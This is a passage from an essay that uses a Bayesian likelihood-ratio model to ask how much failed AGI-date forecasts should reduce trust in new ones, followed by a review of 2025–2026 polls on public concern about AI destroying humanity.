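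likelihood ratio = 0.9 / (0.1 × q + 0.9 × (1 − q))

If q is 50%, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The listener's odds rise from 1:9 to 1.8:9, which is a probability of 17%. The table gives the result for other values of q and for two other base rates.

| Chance that the forecaster is reliable | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 7% | 28% | 60% |
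| 50% | 4% | 17% | 44% |
| 10% | 2% | 11% | 32% |

In the middle column, credence falls from 50% to 11% as trust in the forecaster disappears. But the base rate can matter more than this discount. A listener who starts at 30% and hardly trusts the forecaster ends up at 32%, while one who starts at 10% and is 80% sure the forecaster is reliable reaches only 28%. So two people who agree about the history of false alarms can still disagree about the next forecast.

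Forecasters disagree about the base rate by at least this much. Davidson's calendar-year method, updated, gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but it leaves out all evidence from AI systems themselves. Erdil includes that evidence and gives about 20% before 2029, despite being one of the more skeptical forecasters in the November debate.

A forecaster's own failures affect q much more than other people's do. In this model, a reliable forecaster is only one ninth as likely as an unreliable one to announce a wrong date. If a listener starts out 80% sure that a forecaster is reliable, one failed date cuts that to 31%, and a second cuts it to 5%. The forecaster's next announcement then raises the probability of the event from a base rate of 10% to only about 10.4%. A forecaster who gave a date only a 50% chance should lose much less trust when it fails.

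The listener should estimate q, the probability that the forecaster is reliable, before hearing the forecast. Suppose someone starts with q at 50%, then cuts it to 10% because the forecast date sounds absurdly early. The formula already accounts for that suspicion, because unreliable forecasters announce more wrong dates, so lowering q as well would count it twice.

Listeners should also count direct evidence only once. Suppose a listener judges the findings in METR's report to be three times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by a given date as if it will not. The listener's credence rises from 10% to 25%. Five forecasters then read the same report and predict human-level AI by that date. If the listener multiplies the odds by 1.8 for each of them, credence climbs to 86%, even though nobody has provided new evidence. If the forecasts rest entirely on the report, credence should stay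 at 25%.

The forecasters may know things the public doesn't, since METR's staff saw evidence that the public report leaves out, and Kokotajlo and Christiano know many people in the AI companies. The forecasters may also be better at judging the evidence. That would justify a further increase in credence, though a smaller one than five independent forecasts would.

A q of around 50% is defensible for *AI 2027*, although nobody can measure it. Its scenario has been fairly accurate so far, but it relies on some of the same judgments as earlier forecasts about how progress on tests will turn into general ability. At that level of trust, the forecast would raise a 10% base rate to 17%, or a 30% base rate to 44%, for a listener who had not already used the same evidence. These figures illustrate the size of the discount and are not estimates of when human-level AI will arrive.

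### Failed dates and public concern

Polls show no sign that public concern about AI fell after Musk's date passed at the end of 2025 and the *AI 2027* team moved theirs, as it might have if failed dates had a strong cry-wolf effect. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

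*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll from the same month with similar results, though the word "terrified" is the headline's. People may consider a risk serious without wanting to give up AI. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

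The two polls could show a rise from 53% to two-thirds even if nobody had changed their mind. A person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity could call that a moderate risk but would probably not call it likely.

Other events could also have hidden a cry-wolf effect. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. News organizations around the world covered the warning. Concern might have risen even more without the failed dates.

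The press has treated revisions in both directions as news. In early 2026, articles discussed changes to the *AI 2027* forecasters' dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded with a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explaining that their views had shifted gradually. Croxton's November article, whose headline began "I was seriously wrong," covered experts who now expected superintelligence sooner. This coverage doesn't show how readers responded.

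Attention to AI may behave differently from concern about it. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would become much more prominent among the issues that matter to the public, which its authors called their biggest predictive error. The survey they used showed no increase, although they thought people were paying more attention to AI than a year earlier. A cry-wolf effect could keep attention low, but so could worries about prices or war.

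Many respondents have probably never heard of *AI 2027* or noticed that Musk's date passed, so national averages can't show how people react to failed dates. An experiment could tell a random half of respondents about several failed dates, then ask everyone how worried they are and how much they trust a new forecast.
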